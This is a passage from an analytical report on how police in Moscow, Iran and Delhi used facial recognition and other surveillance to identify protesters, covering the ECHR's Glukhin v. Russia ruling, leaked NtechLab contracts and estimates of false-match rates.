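Court papers that OVD-Info published in *The stalker state* (2023) describe how the detentions worked. When Sfera found a match, its operator alerted officers in the station. On Flag Day an operator texted officers that a woman on the Sfera list "for participation in a rally" had entered Novoperedelkino station. The officers asked her to leave her train and took her to a police room. On 30 September an operator reported a man at 19:44, and officers had detained him on the platform by 19:46. According to the papers, he had been under surveillance since the afternoon of 21 September, the day Putin announced the draft.

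These papers are much stronger evidence than anything in the Glukhin case. Police officers testified that Sfera was used, and one police station wrote to a detainee that the system had identified them as a participant in a rally. How people are added to the lists or removed from them remains secret. Moscow's transport department refused to explain the legal status of people on the lists, arguing that this could reveal technical details of its security equipment.

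Masri interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and all but one had understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them. Police held them for between ten minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them. Seven said police told them the aim was to stop them from protesting, and at least 12 signed either a promise not to protest or a receipt for a warning. Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee who had stood alone in Pushkin Square with an anti-war poster, was going to a protest when officers stopped him. They released him after a few hours and detained him again on his way home.

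Many of the others were going elsewhere. One man was taking his family to the theatre, and a woman was taking her mother to the doctor. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) reported that some of the people detained on Russia Day learned that police had listed them in a "Russia Day bulletin", which suggests that officers would have stopped them whatever they were doing. Pyotr Ivanov, a journalist, told the International Press Institute that the officers who detained him did not know why the system had flagged him. His editors later realised that the reference picture came from a post on their own Telegram channel about his release from an earlier detention, when police had held him while he was covering an anti-war demonstration.

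In October 2022 the metro's facial recognition system flagged Yulia Zhivtsova as if she were a man due for military service, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022). She said it had matched her with a photograph police took when they detained her at an anti-war protest. If so, the software recognised the right person and the mistake was in the list of people to stop, which accuracy tests do not measure. Officers released her, but charged her with discrediting the army because of a "no to war" tattoo on her palm.

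### Mourners, conscripts and foreigners

Navalny died in prison on 16 February 2024, and thousands of people came to his funeral in Moscow on 1 March. In the days before, the authorities put up new cameras around the church and the cemetery, according to Semafor. Four days after the funeral, plain-clothes officers detained Yegor Komlev as he left home. He had attended the funeral and laid flowers at a memorial in February, and police said they had identified him from surveillance footage, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least four Muscovites detained for publicly mourning Alexey Navalny* (2024). Police charged one woman with displaying a banned symbol because she was heard in a video saying "Glory to the heroes", a Ukrainian salute, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities using video footage to identify and arrest people* (2024).

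Police admitted using footage in these cases, but the use of facial recognition is again an inference, though OVD-Info's spokesman called it likely. According to Human Rights Without Frontiers' *After Navalny's death, the repression is alive and well*, OVD-Info counted more than 15 people whom police detained after identifying them by camera at the mourning events that followed Navalny's death.

There have been fewer protests since then. OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026) found that arrests at protests fell to a third of the 2024 figure, the lowest of any year of the war. The group does not see this as a relaxation, because the average sentence in political cases has risen from six years to eight since 2021. Some Muscovites still demonstrate, and in October 2026 police detained about 60 people after an authorised Communist Party rally in the city, according to The New Voice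 of Ukraine's *Russian police round up 60 demonstrators following authorized KPRF rally in Moscow* (2026).

The most recent reported uses of the metro's facial recognition system mainly involve people other than protesters. In October 2025 a legal aid group, the Civil Alliance of Russia, said that police had used it to detain a 19-year-old who was contesting his conscription order. At the conscription centre he found about 20 other young men who were reportedly there for the same reason, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Drafts* (2025). The group said this happens because enlistment offices mark anyone who appeals as a draft dodger in government databases. In August 2026, RFE/RL (2026) reported, the Interior Ministry announced that an "experiment" in the metro had proved effective and that it would regularly repeat such operations,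 including in other regions. The operation seems to have been aimed at foreigners. The ministry did not explain the technology, but its video showed officers checking face matches in an app.

Extending the surveillance from protesters to conscripts and foreigners required no new cameras, only adding names to a list. The same would be true if large protests returned.

### The judgment of July 2023

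The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously on 4 July 2023 that Russia had violated the rights to private life and freedom of expression, which are protected by Articles 8 and 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It was the first ruling by an international court on facial recognition.

The Article 10 finding concerned Glukhin's conviction. The judges doubted that anyone could have foreseen a piece of cardboard counting as a "quickly (de)assembled object". More importantly, he had not blocked anyone or damaged anything, and the Russian courts had given no reason for punishing him beyond the missing notification.

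The judges first asked whether police had a legal basis under Article 8 for what they did. The law on operational-search activities did not provide one, since it covers only crimes and Glukhin's offence was administrative. Other laws did allow police to collect evidence on minor offences and to use the metro cameras. But the judges had "strong doubts" about the quality of those laws, which allowed facial recognition in any court case, however trivial. The laws set no limits on whom police could target, and the government did not show that they included rules on authorisation, storage or supervision. The judges said detailed rules and "strong safeguards against the risk of abuse and arbitrariness" were essential, above all for live facial recognition.

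In assessing proportionality, the judges described facial recognition as "highly intrusive" and said that live use needs the highest level of justification. The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which Convention law protects more strictly. He had protested peacefully, and his offence was minor. The judges concluded that using the technology on him met no "pressing social need" and warned that such use could have a chilling effect on protest.

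### Does the ruling forbid anything?

The campaign group ARTICLE 19, which had intervened in the case, called the ruling groundbreaking. Monika Zalnieriute's case note *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), in the American Journal of International Law, is much more critical. She accuses the court of "procedural fetishism", meaning that it asks whether a surveillance system follows the right procedures but never whether the state should have such a system at all. In her view, this makes mass facial recognition look acceptable once a government has written some rules. She also thinks the court's emphasis on Glukhin's harmless behaviour suggests that police may use the technology on protesters who behave badly. She doubts that the court would be as strict with a democracy, since in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) it accepted mass interception of communications in principle and objected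 only to inadequate safeguards.

In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the judges expressed doubts about the law's safeguards, but they found a violation because the use of facial recognition was itself unnecessary. On that reasoning, a state with excellent rules would also lose if it used facial recognition to find a peaceful demonstrator for failing to file a form. This limits what police may do and would cover many of the cases in Moscow. Jomart Joldoshev's commentary for the US Federal Bar Association, also titled *Glukhin v. Russia*, takes the favourable view that the ordinary proportionality test proved able to deal with a new technology.

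Zalnieriute makes a stronger point about what the judges left open. They wrote that they were not deciding whether facial recognition can be justified in general, and they accepted that fighting serious crime depends on modern techniques. Little in the ruling would stop a government with detailed rules from scanning a march for people wanted for violence. Cocito adds that the judges did not address the fact that live facial recognition equally affects everyone who passes the camera. They considered only the harm to Glukhin, although the cameras that allegedly found him would also have scanned everyone else in the station.

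The judgment quotes two positions stricter than the court's own. In 2020, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights recommended that states never use facial recognition to identify peaceful participants in an assembly. In 2023, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that remote identification in public spaces has no place in a democratic society. The judges came close to the first position but did not adopt the second. Courts usually decide only the case before them, so the judgment leaves open whether police may scan a whole crowd.

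The ruling has had no visible effect in Russia. The Russian government stopped corresponding with the court in March 2022, and the country ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September that year. The court could still decide the case because the events took place in 2019, and it awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. But according to OVD-Info, Russia refuses to comply even with judgments about events before its departure.

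By the end of 2022, people detained preventively had filed 18 lawsuits in Russian courts with OVD-Info's help, and they lost every known first-instance ruling. Those detained before 16 September 2022 can still apply to the European Court of Human Rights. They include everyone police stopped on the three public holidays, who make up 121 of the 141 people in OVD-Info's count. Their cases look stronger than Glukhin's, since police at least accused him of an offence. People detained after 16 September, including Navalny's mourners, can complain only to United Nations bodies.

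## Iran: identifying protesters after the crackdown

Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026 and spent the following months tracking down others. They had street cameras, drones, databases that tie SIM cards to named people, and face-matching software from NtechLab, the Russian firm that also supplied Moscow. The authorities had built much of this system before the protests to enforce the dress code for women. It is harder to tell how much each tool contributed than it is in Moscow, because independent reporters cannot work freely in Iran and no court papers like the Russian ones seem to have become public.

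### Policing headscarves by text message

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public, and until 2022 the morality police enforced this largely through street patrols. On 16 September 2022 Mahsa Jina Amini, a young Kurdish woman, died in their custody. The protests that followed lasted nearly six months. Security forces killed more than 500 people and detained 22,000, according to Emily Blout, a historian of Iranian media. The security forces used camera footage to find demonstrators, but experts still disagree about whether software identified the faces in it.

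Footage can lead to an arrest without any such software. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026), part of an investigation for the French journalism organisation Forbidden Stories, describes a case from that period in which a bank's camera filmed a man called Mansur handing out leaflets. Security forces obtained the recording and went to his 13-year-old daughter's school to arrest her. Mansur believes the recording led them there.

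After Amini's death the patrols were a political liability, and there had never been enough officers to stop every woman without a headscarf. Text messages took over much of the patrols' work, according to *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of Surveillance and Interception on Citizens* (2025), a study by Holistic Resilience, an Iran-focused digital rights group. An officer, a volunteer or a camera picks out a woman, a database links her phone number or number plate to a name, and the system sends a warning or a fine. The chairman of parliament's judiciary committee said that offenders should "be identified through facial recognition, not physical confrontation". This avoids the kind of encounter that killed Amini, but it also lets police reach far more people. The authorities said that in three months of 2023 they had sent one million texts, seized 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000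 repeat offenders to the courts, Blout writes.

Nazer, a police app, lets officers and civilians report a car in which a woman has uncovered hair by entering the number plate, place and time. The system flags the car and texts its registered owner, who may not be the woman reported. One message to a ride-hailing driver gave the square and the exact minute of the offence and threatened to impound the car for 15 days. In September 2024 the police extended Nazer to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

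To identify women on foot, police have used IMSI-catchers, which imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones reveal their subscriber numbers. Police look up these numbers in Shahkar, a database that links each SIM card to a national identity number. Another database, Hamta, registers the handsets. Blout describes a woman, a composite of two people whose cases the rights group Miaan documented, who walked unveiled through a historic square in Isfahan and received a warning within 15 minutes, as did her father. A further system, Siam, lets the authorities follow a phone's movements and slow its data connection, according to *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times.

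Parliament wrote these methods into a dress code law in 2023. Article 29 requires police to use cameras, artificial intelligence and reports from citizens. Article 64 requires public bodies, banks and businesses to give police their camera footage, identity numbers and location data. Blout reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian refused to enforce the new rules, so these articles are better evidence of the security services' aims than of their capabilities.

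UN investigators wrote in March 2025 that new facial recognition software had reportedly been installed at the entrance gate of Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran in April 2024. Facial recognition is easy to use at a campus gate because people pass one at a time and a university normally has photographs of its students. In December 2023, a journalist from Khorasan, an outlet close to the government, photographed a control screen in the Mashhad metro that showed passengers' faces with their age and sex, and asked the city to explain its purpose. Software can estimate age and sex without identifying anyone, so the photograph does not prove that the metro was identifying passengers.

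Holistic Resilience found that during the 2025 dress code campaign in Tehran, Mashhad, Shiraz and Isfahan, police identified women through number plates, ownership records and phone data rather than their faces. Many women stopped covering their hair anyway. One journalist told Blout that the authorities were avoiding mass arrests because "there are just too many of them".

### The killings and arrests of January 2026

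On 28 December 2025, merchants in Tehran closed their shops over inflation and the collapse of the currency. The protests soon turned against the government and reached about 200 towns and cities in all 31 provinces, according to the UK Home Office's *Iran* (2026), a bulletin for officials who decide asylum claims. On 8 January the authorities cut the internet and telephone lines. Security forces fired on crowds across the country that night and the next. The protests shrank sharply in the following days, and the bulletin mentions only one protest between 14 and 28 January.

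The blackout is one reason why the highest estimate of deaths is almost twelve times the lowest.

| Who made the estimate | Date in 2026 | Deaths | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian government and state media | late January | 3,117 | 3,000 |
| HRANA, a US-based news agency run by human rights activists | 28 January | 6,221 confirmed, 17,091 under investigation | 42,324 |
| Iran Human Rights, a monitoring group | 29 January | "thousands" | at least 40,000 |
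| HRANA | mid-February | more than 7,000 | more than 50,000 |
| Time magazine | 25 January | 30,304 on 8 and 9 January alone | |
| Iran International, a London-based Persian broadcaster | 25 January | more than 36,500 | |

HRANA separates the deaths it has confirmed from those it is still checking, so its confirmed count is close to a minimum. If every case it was checking on 28 January had proved to be a death, its total would have been 23,312. The two highest figures are in a Wikipedia article, *Arrests during the 2025-2026 Iran protests*. Time's figure came from a list of deaths registered in civilian hospitals. The government's figure is the least credible, because the government has undercounted or not reported deaths in earlier unrest, according to the Associated Press.

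The official arrest figure, which Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests* (2026) attributes to state media, also looks too low beside other official statements collected by Human Rights Watch (2026). The intelligence arm of the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers directly to the supreme leader, said that the security forces had summoned at least 11,000 people by 26 January. A judiciary spokesman said that prosecutors had received 10,538 cases and issued 8,843 indictments by 17 February. Some of those people may have been charged without being arrested, but probably not two thirds of them.

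Officials justified these measures on security grounds. They called protesters terrorists and foreign agents, and described the unrest as the "thirteenth day" of the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, according to Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed*, which summarises a CNN report.

### How agents found people afterwards

In late December, while people were still marching, the first sign of surveillance came when some Iranians received a text saying that the authorities had noted their "presence at illegal gatherings" and were monitoring them. The Irish Times reports that researchers later concluded the government had most likely used phone location data. Mobile networks can approximately locate each phone, and Shahkar supplies the owner's name, so the authorities could compile a list of people near a protest without seeing anyone's face. The list would include people who lived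 or worked beside the route and miss anyone who had left their phone at home.

Many of the arrests came days or weeks later, at people's homes and workplaces. At 2 a.m. on 16 January, agents in half a dozen cars arrived at the home of Nyusha and Mona Nakhii, sisters aged 37 and 25, made them give up their phone passwords and took them away. A friend told the Associated Press that the authorities accused them of joining the protests a week earlier. Shiva Nazarahari, whose committee tracks detainees, said agents were going through footage from street cameras, shop cameras and drones to trace people to where they lived or worked. Human Rights Watch also concluded, from witness accounts and Iranian state media reports, that the authorities were using camera and drone footage to trace people.

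The camera network seems to have been less complete than its designers intended. The Irish Times reports that private owners' cameras share a live feed with the government. But Iran International's *Security forces pressure shop owners to hand over CCTV footage* (17 January 2026) described agents visiting businesses in person to get recordings, which they would have had little need to do if the shops had been connected.

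Two former officers told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that commanders from different agencies met in secret control rooms, where huge screens showed live feeds from many of Tehran's cameras, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Dostor's account of the October 2026 investigation. By their account, similar rooms existed elsewhere. Drones followed marches, and the rooms also received intercepted communications, social media posts and reports from plain-clothes agents, some of whom steered marches towards waiting forces. T13's *La "máquina de matar" secreta del régimen de Irán* (2026) reports that Deutsche Welle could not verify one officer's claim that he had never fired on protesters, and that Iran's embassy in Berlin "categorically" rejected the allegations. Live feeds let commanders direct forces towards a crowd, but to identify the people in it, someone still has to recognise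 their faces, check their phones or use matching software.

There is little direct evidence that software identified protesters in January. The Irish Times cites Iranians and one unnamed security official who said that interrogators relied on facial recognition and phone data. The official's account is valuable because it comes from inside the government. Detainees are less able to know, since an interrogator with a photograph could falsely claim that a computer identified the person in it. Other Iranians said that facial recognition or location data had wrongly identified them.

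Misidentifying a protester is especially dangerous in Iran because the error is unlikely to be corrected afterwards. Human Rights Watch documented beatings and sexual violence in detention, and analysed 139 televised confessions that it considers forced. A prisoner told the group that interrogators dictated confessions and gave electric shocks to people who refused to sign. If software or an officer picks the wrong person, who then confesses under torture, the confession will appear to confirm the match. On 3 February a court in Qom sentenced Saleh Mohammadi, a 19-year-old wrestler, to death over the killing of a member of the security forces. He said he had confessed under torture.

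### What Iran bought, and what it can do with it

Two investigations differ on Iran's technical abilities. In December 2025 Holistic Resilience wrote that "full fledged facial recognition" was still technically out of reach. In March 2026 Abdelilah and Métézeau published details of leaked contracts under which Iranian companies and public bodies had been acquiring FindFace, NtechLab's facial recognition software, since 2019.

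According to Holistic Resilience, Iranian cities and agencies had imported Chinese cameras that could support facial recognition, and Iranian firms and universities were working on their own algorithms. Pilot projects ran in metro stations and shopping centres. But the group says the country had no central system for analysing the footage, no stable domestic algorithm, and trouble connecting cameras to the national identity databases. It calls this a "pre-data" phase, in which the state collects pictures and locations that it cannot yet analyse automatically. It considers officials' claims about artificial intelligence largely propaganda. This is plausible, since people who believe that cameras recognise them may obey even if the cameras do not. In February 2026 Biometric Update's *Iran marries surveillance infrastructure, national ID to control population* attributed the same conclusions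 to a group called Raaznet. One sentence it quotes is identical to one from Holistic Resilience, so this is probably the same research.

The contracts cover a part of the market that Holistic Resilience did not discuss.

| Date | Buyer or licensee | What it received | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Rasadco, an Iranian start-up | authorisation from NtechLab to install FindFace in Iran | not reported |
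| 2020 | Sharif University of Technology, Tehran | two contracts for "surveillance" | not reported |
| November 2020 | BPO, an electronics and IT supplier | searches of recorded images among 100 million faces | 4 billion rials (about €80,000) |
| August 2021 | BPO and Samaneh Gostar Amin | live matching on 200 cameras | nearly 9 billion rials (about €180,000) |
| not reported | City of Mashhad | facial recognition software for an unlimited period | 3 billion rials (about €65,000) |

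Several companies link NtechLab in Moscow to the Iranian security services. NtechLab's chief executive at the time, Alexander Minin, signed the agreement with Rasadco. Kama, another Iranian company, whose head is a member of the Revolutionary Guards, later took over Rasadco's role after a merger and sold the licence to BPO. Abdelilah and Métézeau call BPO a shell company that the state uses to hide purchases. The stamps of BPO and Samaneh Gostar Amin on the 2021 contract carry the same signature. Samaneh Gostar Amin held shares in a subsidiary of Zaeem, a company that served the Revolutionary Guards and the defence and intelligence ministries. According to an internal Kama document, the Guards and the intelligence ministry used FindFace. None of the companies or agencies answered the journalists' questions.

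The two BPO contracts were for different things. The 2020 licence was for retrospective searches and had a capacity of 100 million faces, more than Iran's population of about 90 million. The contract does not show which photographs the buyers loaded, though the state holds pictures of its citizens for identity cards, passports and driving licences. The licence was priced at roughly the same as a luxury car, so cost would not have stopped an agency from searching protest footage.

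The 2021 contract was for live matching on 200 cameras, at about €900 per camera, with storage for 300 million "events", each of which is one detected face. If every camera recorded 5,000 faces a day, the store would hold about 300 days of movements. Two hundred cameras could cover the busiest metro stations in one city, but far from the whole country. Moscow had connected more than 3,000 cameras by 2017.

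FindFace also has a function that NtechLab calls "interaction tracking". An operator starts with one face from a metro platform, and the software lists people connected with that person, possibly dozens of them. The journalists do not explain the calculation. Presumably the software counts how often cameras record two faces close together, and so separates friends and relatives from strangers who shared a platform once. Nima Fatemi, a cybersecurity researcher who studied the documents, said the result is a "social map" with other details, such as number plates, attached. A protester who hid their face on 8 January could therefore come to the authorities' attention through a friend who did not. The function would also list people whose only connection with a protest is knowing somebody who went.

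NtechLab claims in a promotional document that it can identify a face among 500 million in less than a second with 98% probability. The document does not give the rate of false matches. An error rate of one in a million, which gave 19 false matches per search of Britain's custody images, would give about 100 per search of 100 million faces.

The journalists also saw 2021 promotional videos in which the software runs on real footage from Panzdah-e Khordad metro station in Tehran, marking faces at the turnstiles and estimating each passenger's age, sex and mood. The videos do not show that the software checked passengers against a police watchlist, or that anybody used it after the demonstration.

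The contracts prove that companies close to the security services bought capable software, and the Kama document is good evidence that two agencies used it, but neither proves that anyone used it on the January protests. Fatemi said only "I assume that it was operational during this period", reasoning that the state was deploying everything it had. The assumption is reasonable, and the many home arrests that followed are consistent with retrospective searches. But seized phones, informants, location data and officers who knew the local protesters could also have led to those arrests. In Moscow, similarity scores printed in the case files showed that such software had been used to identify some defendants. Abdelilah and Métézeau found no similar evidence in Iran.

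The two investigations contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Holistic Resilience is probably still right that Iran has no national network that identifies people as they walk past. But it was wrong, or at least too sweeping, to say that full facial recognition was out of reach, because searching recorded footage requires only the footage, reference photographs and a software licence. Both investigations describe domestic software as weak. Ali, a pseudonymous Iranian source who knows the security industry, told the journalists that local products cannot handle moving faces in a live stream, which would explain why the agencies bought a Russian one. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further than either investigation and describes a shift from manual review to networked systems that can match faces across different times and places. The contracts make that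 possible in some places, but 200 cameras are little evidence of it on a national scale.

### Since the war began

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump called on Iranians to take over their government. The next day the Revolutionary Guards texted the population that they would treat any action disrupting security as cooperation with the enemy.

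Iran International reported that the strikes also hit the institutions that had suppressed the protests, including intelligence compounds, police stations and bases of the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia. In April, a riot police officer told the journal Liberties that many colleagues were dead and the rest had dispersed to places such as hospitals and shopping malls (*Interviews with the Riot Police in Iran*, 2026). How much of the camera network and its software survived is unknown.

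Repression continued despite the damage. By June, Iranians were saying the climate of fear was worse than before the war, according to RFE/RL's *'Afraid To Talk'*. In October, Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), based on more than 75 interviews, described the fiercest repression in decades. Authorities had executed at least 34 people in connection with the January protests, according to the UN and human rights groups cited in Gooya News' Persian summary of the Reuters investigation.

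In the individual cases in these reports, the authorities relied more on older methods than on cameras. Pouriya, a 21-year-old engineering student, spent days in jail for filming protests in his home town. In March he faced a much graver allegation, when investigators said he had been involved in killing a local official. After Zahra, a 23-year-old student in Istanbul, posted in support of the protesters on Instagram, intelligence officers threatened to arrest her mother. During an interrogation, they showed her father a file of about 500 pages on her online activity and a list of his property.

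Informers can follow people like Zahra in Turkey, beyond the reach of Iran's cameras. In September the authorities asked loyalists to send information about dissidents abroad to an online portal or a messaging app, according to The National's *Iran begins new push to 'identify and punish traitors' living abroad* (2026). Nazer had already accustomed the public to reporting women's number plates in much the same way.

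## Delhi: from the 2020 riots to the 2026 student protests

In August 2026 Delhi's police told India's Supreme Court that facial recognition had matched 2,873 people with criminal records at a student protest within one week. The police originally acquired the software to trace missing children, after the Delhi High Court directed them to do so in 2018. *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), a joint investigation by the Pulitzer Center and the Indian news site The Wire, reports that by February 2020 police admitted they also used it in investigations.

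### A list of "rabble-rousers"

In 2019 The Indian Express reported that police were running the software on three collections of faces. According to The News Minute's *Delhi Police’s AI surveillance network and why it’s under scrutiny*, these held more than 150,000 "history-sheeters" (people on whom Indian police keep a standing file because of past cases), 2,000 terror suspects, and a group police called "rabble-rousers and miscreants". Police compiled the last collection from protest footage and gave no formal definition of "rabble-rousers", so it could include people who had never been charged.

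That December, police used faces from protest footage to screen a rally held by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Cameras at the metal detectors filmed everyone entering, and software compared each face with the stored ones within five seconds. Police reportedly wanted to keep out people who might shout slogans or raise banners. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, sent police and the home ministry a legal notice asking them to stop, but they continued.

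### Identifying rioters in 2020

In February 2020 Hindus and Muslims clashed in north-east Delhi over a law that gave some refugees a faster route to citizenship but excluded Muslims. More than 50 people died, most of them Muslims. In March the home minister, Amit Shah, told the upper house of parliament that facial recognition software had identified 1,922 perpetrators. Police later said they had used it in more than 750 riot cases, which is nearly all of them.

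Neither number measures how often the software was right. The Wire divided Shah's 1,922 by the 2,619 people police had arrested by 2025 to get 73%, but the two figures may not refer to the same people. Using software in a case also does not mean that it solved the case.

The Wire's best documented example is the killing of Ratan Lal, a head constable who was shot in the Chand Bagh area. The investigating officer said police had identified all 29 accused using AI Vision, facial recognition software from the Indian company Innefu Labs, and Amped FIVE, a video enhancement tool. A defence lawyer said police matched frames from cameras in the surrounding alleys with three short videos of the violence filmed by onlookers. Such a match is meant to show that someone recorded by a camera near home also took part in the attack, but it does not supply the person's name.

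In March 2020, police arrested a man whom The Wire calls Ali, and he spent more than four and a half years in jail before a court granted him bail. His lawyer said the stone-thrower in the onlooker's video wore a black shirt and a white jacket, while Ali, on the street camera, wore a different-coloured shirt and no jacket. Another accused man, whom The Wire calls Mohammed, spent about two years in jail and said the man whom police took for him was at least five inches taller. Police held no identification parade for either man. The Wire concluded that police had arrested both on a match alone. Much of this is the defence's account, but the investigating officer's statement supports the central point. Courts have since granted bail to 27 of the 29 accused and discharged another.

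Some of these identifications probably did not come from facial recognition. The Wire found that police had identified several accused from side views or even from behind, and Mohammed said police identified him mainly by his white shirt and black trousers. Software cannot recognise a face from the back of a head, so officers must have judged by clothes or build in those cases. Calling this facial recognition made it sound more scientific than it was. A prosecutor also told the High Court that the Amped software was enough to identify someone, although it is designed to improve images.

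In 2022 Delhi police disclosed that they treat a similarity score of 80% or more as a positive match. A score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that police have the right person, and the same is true of the 77.87% printed in a Moscow student's case file.

### What the acquittals do and do not show

Most of the riot cases that courts have decided ended without a conviction. BBC's *Five years since deadly Delhi riots, many police cases are falling apart* examined 126 of them and found that more than 80% had ended in acquittal or discharge. Kaiser and Pankaj report similar police figures from March 2026. Courts had acquitted 386 people in 109 cases and convicted 51 people in 22. Police were still investigating 249 of the 757 cases and had closed another 75 for lack of evidence.

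This does not mean that the software had an error rate of 80%, because an acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove what someone did, while a false match is a mistake about who they are. Ali and Mohammed lived in the area, so a camera could correctly place them in an alley without showing that they had attacked anyone. Police accused another man, Sandip Bhati, of dragging and beating a Muslim during the riots. The full video showed him saving the man, and a court found that police had manipulated the clip to frame him. That accusation could be false even if he had been identified correctly.

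Many cases failed for reasons unrelated to cameras. Witnesses withdrew their support for the prosecution, and judges doubted whether some police witnesses had been present. It is also unknown how many of the 126 cases included a face match in the evidence, and a conviction does not prove that a match was correct. Measuring false matches would require listing every match and checking each one against independent evidence, such as phone location or a witness who picked the suspect out of a lineup.

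The acquittals cast doubt on the human check of matches. Judges criticised the police in dozens of the 126 cases, sometimes for writing charges in advance or falsely implicating people. An officer who has already decided whom to charge can use a match to justify that decision rather than test it.

### The camera network

Police have since connected far more cameras. In February 2026 Shah opened the latest phase of the Safe City project, which links cameras to a command centre at police headquarters. According to The News Minute, police said that 2,100 cameras with AI functions were working, out of 10,000 planned for the first phase, and that they had connected more than 15,000 older ones. The Internet Freedom Foundation puts the network at about 25,000 cameras, including metro and railway cameras. The software can detect faces, read number plates, recognise hand gestures and estimate crowd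 density.

Reported sizes of the face database behind the network vary widely. In 2025 a senior officer cited more than 20,000 known criminals, while reports on security for Independence Day that year gave about 300,000 records and a later trade report about 350,000. Some of these figures may describe separate watchlists rather than growth in a single one.

### Jantar Mantar, June and July 2026

In May 2026 the authorities cancelled the results of the national entrance exam for medical schools because the paper had probably leaked. About 2.2 million students had competed for roughly 130,000 places. The Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical movement, took up their cause. Its name mocks the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party and refers to a remark by the Chief Justice comparing jobless young people to cockroaches. On 20 June it began a sit-in, with police permission, at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's customary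 protest site, and called for the education minister to resign. On 20 July protesters marched towards parliament, and police used tear gas, pellet guns, electric shock devices and long bamboo sticks on them. Police say the march was illegal and that groups of protesters attacked lone officers. The minister resigned, and the organisers ended the protest on 25 July.

The surveillance is unusually well documented because reporters saw much of it and police confirmed part of it. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) is a first-hand account by reporters who covered the protests. A. A. Rahim, an opposition member of parliament, collected further details, some from press reports and official records, in *Writ Petition under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (2026).

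| Equipment | Reported use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tower | filming the site around the clock | Inzamam and Kar |
| Drones, hired photographers and body cameras | filming the crowd | Inzamam and Kar |
| Four units at entrances and exits | live facial recognition | police |
| Ikshana, a van with eight cameras | live facial recognition | Inzamam and Kar; Rahim |
| AjnaLens smart glasses | live facial recognition | Rahim |
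| Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses | filming | Inzamam and Kar; The News Minute |
| Abhigyan, a phone app | checking fingerprints against a national database | Rahim |
| Safe City cameras | identifying people involved in the clashes afterwards | police |

The drones at Jantar Mantar carried cameras, whereas police in neighbouring Haryana have used drones to drop tear gas on protesters. Reports describe the Meta smart glasses as a recording device, while Rahim alleges that the AjnaLens glasses compared faces with a database as officers looked at people. His evidence includes purchase records, which are good evidence that police own the AjnaLens glasses but weaker evidence that officers wore them at this protest.

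The Ikshana van comes from CP Plus, an Indian camera company whose software is part of the live monitoring. Rahim fears that this lets the company see protesters' data, because police have not disclosed any agreement on how it must handle that data.

Protesters also described police tactics that do not require facial recognition. William Tharien, a 19-year-old who had sat the exam, told Inzamam and Kar that police at metro stations were picking out students from footage by their bags or the style of their masks. Aishe Ghosh, a former student union president, alleged in a court petition that officers had threatened to send photographs of protesters to their parents and colleges. Such a threat is more convincing when protesters believe that police can identify anyone by their face.

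### Testing the figure of 2,873

Police sources said the aim was to stop people with criminal backgrounds from exploiting the protest to cause disorder. This was a serious reason after the violence of 20 July. *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026) cites police sources as saying that the system looked for wanted people, absconders, history-sheeters and "bad characters", a police category for habitual offenders. In an affidavit to the Supreme Court, police wrote that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each. *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* (Roy) reports that police also said the system does not build or keep profiles of everyone present.

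The count is hard to judge because reports of the affidavit do not give the number of faces scanned. Rahim puts the peak crowd at more than 10,000, while Inzamam and Kar write of tens of thousands of students over the weeks of protest. Delhi has more than 20 million people, so a database of 350,000 would cover less than 2% of them. If the crowd had resembled the city as a whole, the cameras would have had to scan more than 160,000 different people to find 2,873 who were really in the database.

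This gap has several possible explanations. Criminals may have infiltrated the protest, as police feared. Experienced activists are also likely to have police cases from earlier demonstrations. Cameras at the entrances may have scanned many passers-by, and the count includes 26 July, the day after the protest ended. The rest could be false matches. Using the earlier calculation for a march, software as accurate as Corsight's at threshold 55 would make roughly 340 false matches in 100,000 passes against a list of 350,000. Police have not published the threshold they used at Jantar Mantar. Even if it was the 80% they disclosed in 2022, the meaning of that figure depends on the program, and Rahim calls it scientifically unvalidated.

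The strongest evidence of false matches comes from prison records. Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest* reports that a check of police, jail and court records for 205 of the people the system flagged found at least 25 who were in Delhi prisons on the dates when it placed them at Jantar Mantar. This is a second-hand account on an exam-preparation site, and it is unclear how the 205 were chosen. If the account and the prison records are right, at least 12% of those matches were wrong.

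The real share is probably higher, because the check could detect a false match only if the wrongly named person was in prison at the time. Suppose, for illustration, that false matches fall evenly across the database and that a quarter of the people in it were in prison. The 25 cases would then imply about 100 false matches among the 205. A sample made up mostly of people accused of murder or rape would contain more prisoners and imply fewer undetected errors.

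Police told the court that the system contains people they have already "booked", so a "criminal record" here means that police have registered a case against someone, not that a court has convicted them. According to LiveLaw's *No Excessive Force Used Against Student Protesters, Parliament March Was Illegal*, the affidavit described the 2,873 as having criminal charges against them, including murder and rape. The difference between a charge and a conviction is large in Delhi, where courts acquitted 386 people over the 2020 riots. Police have not disclosed what the database contains, so it is unclear whether they remove someone after an acquittal.

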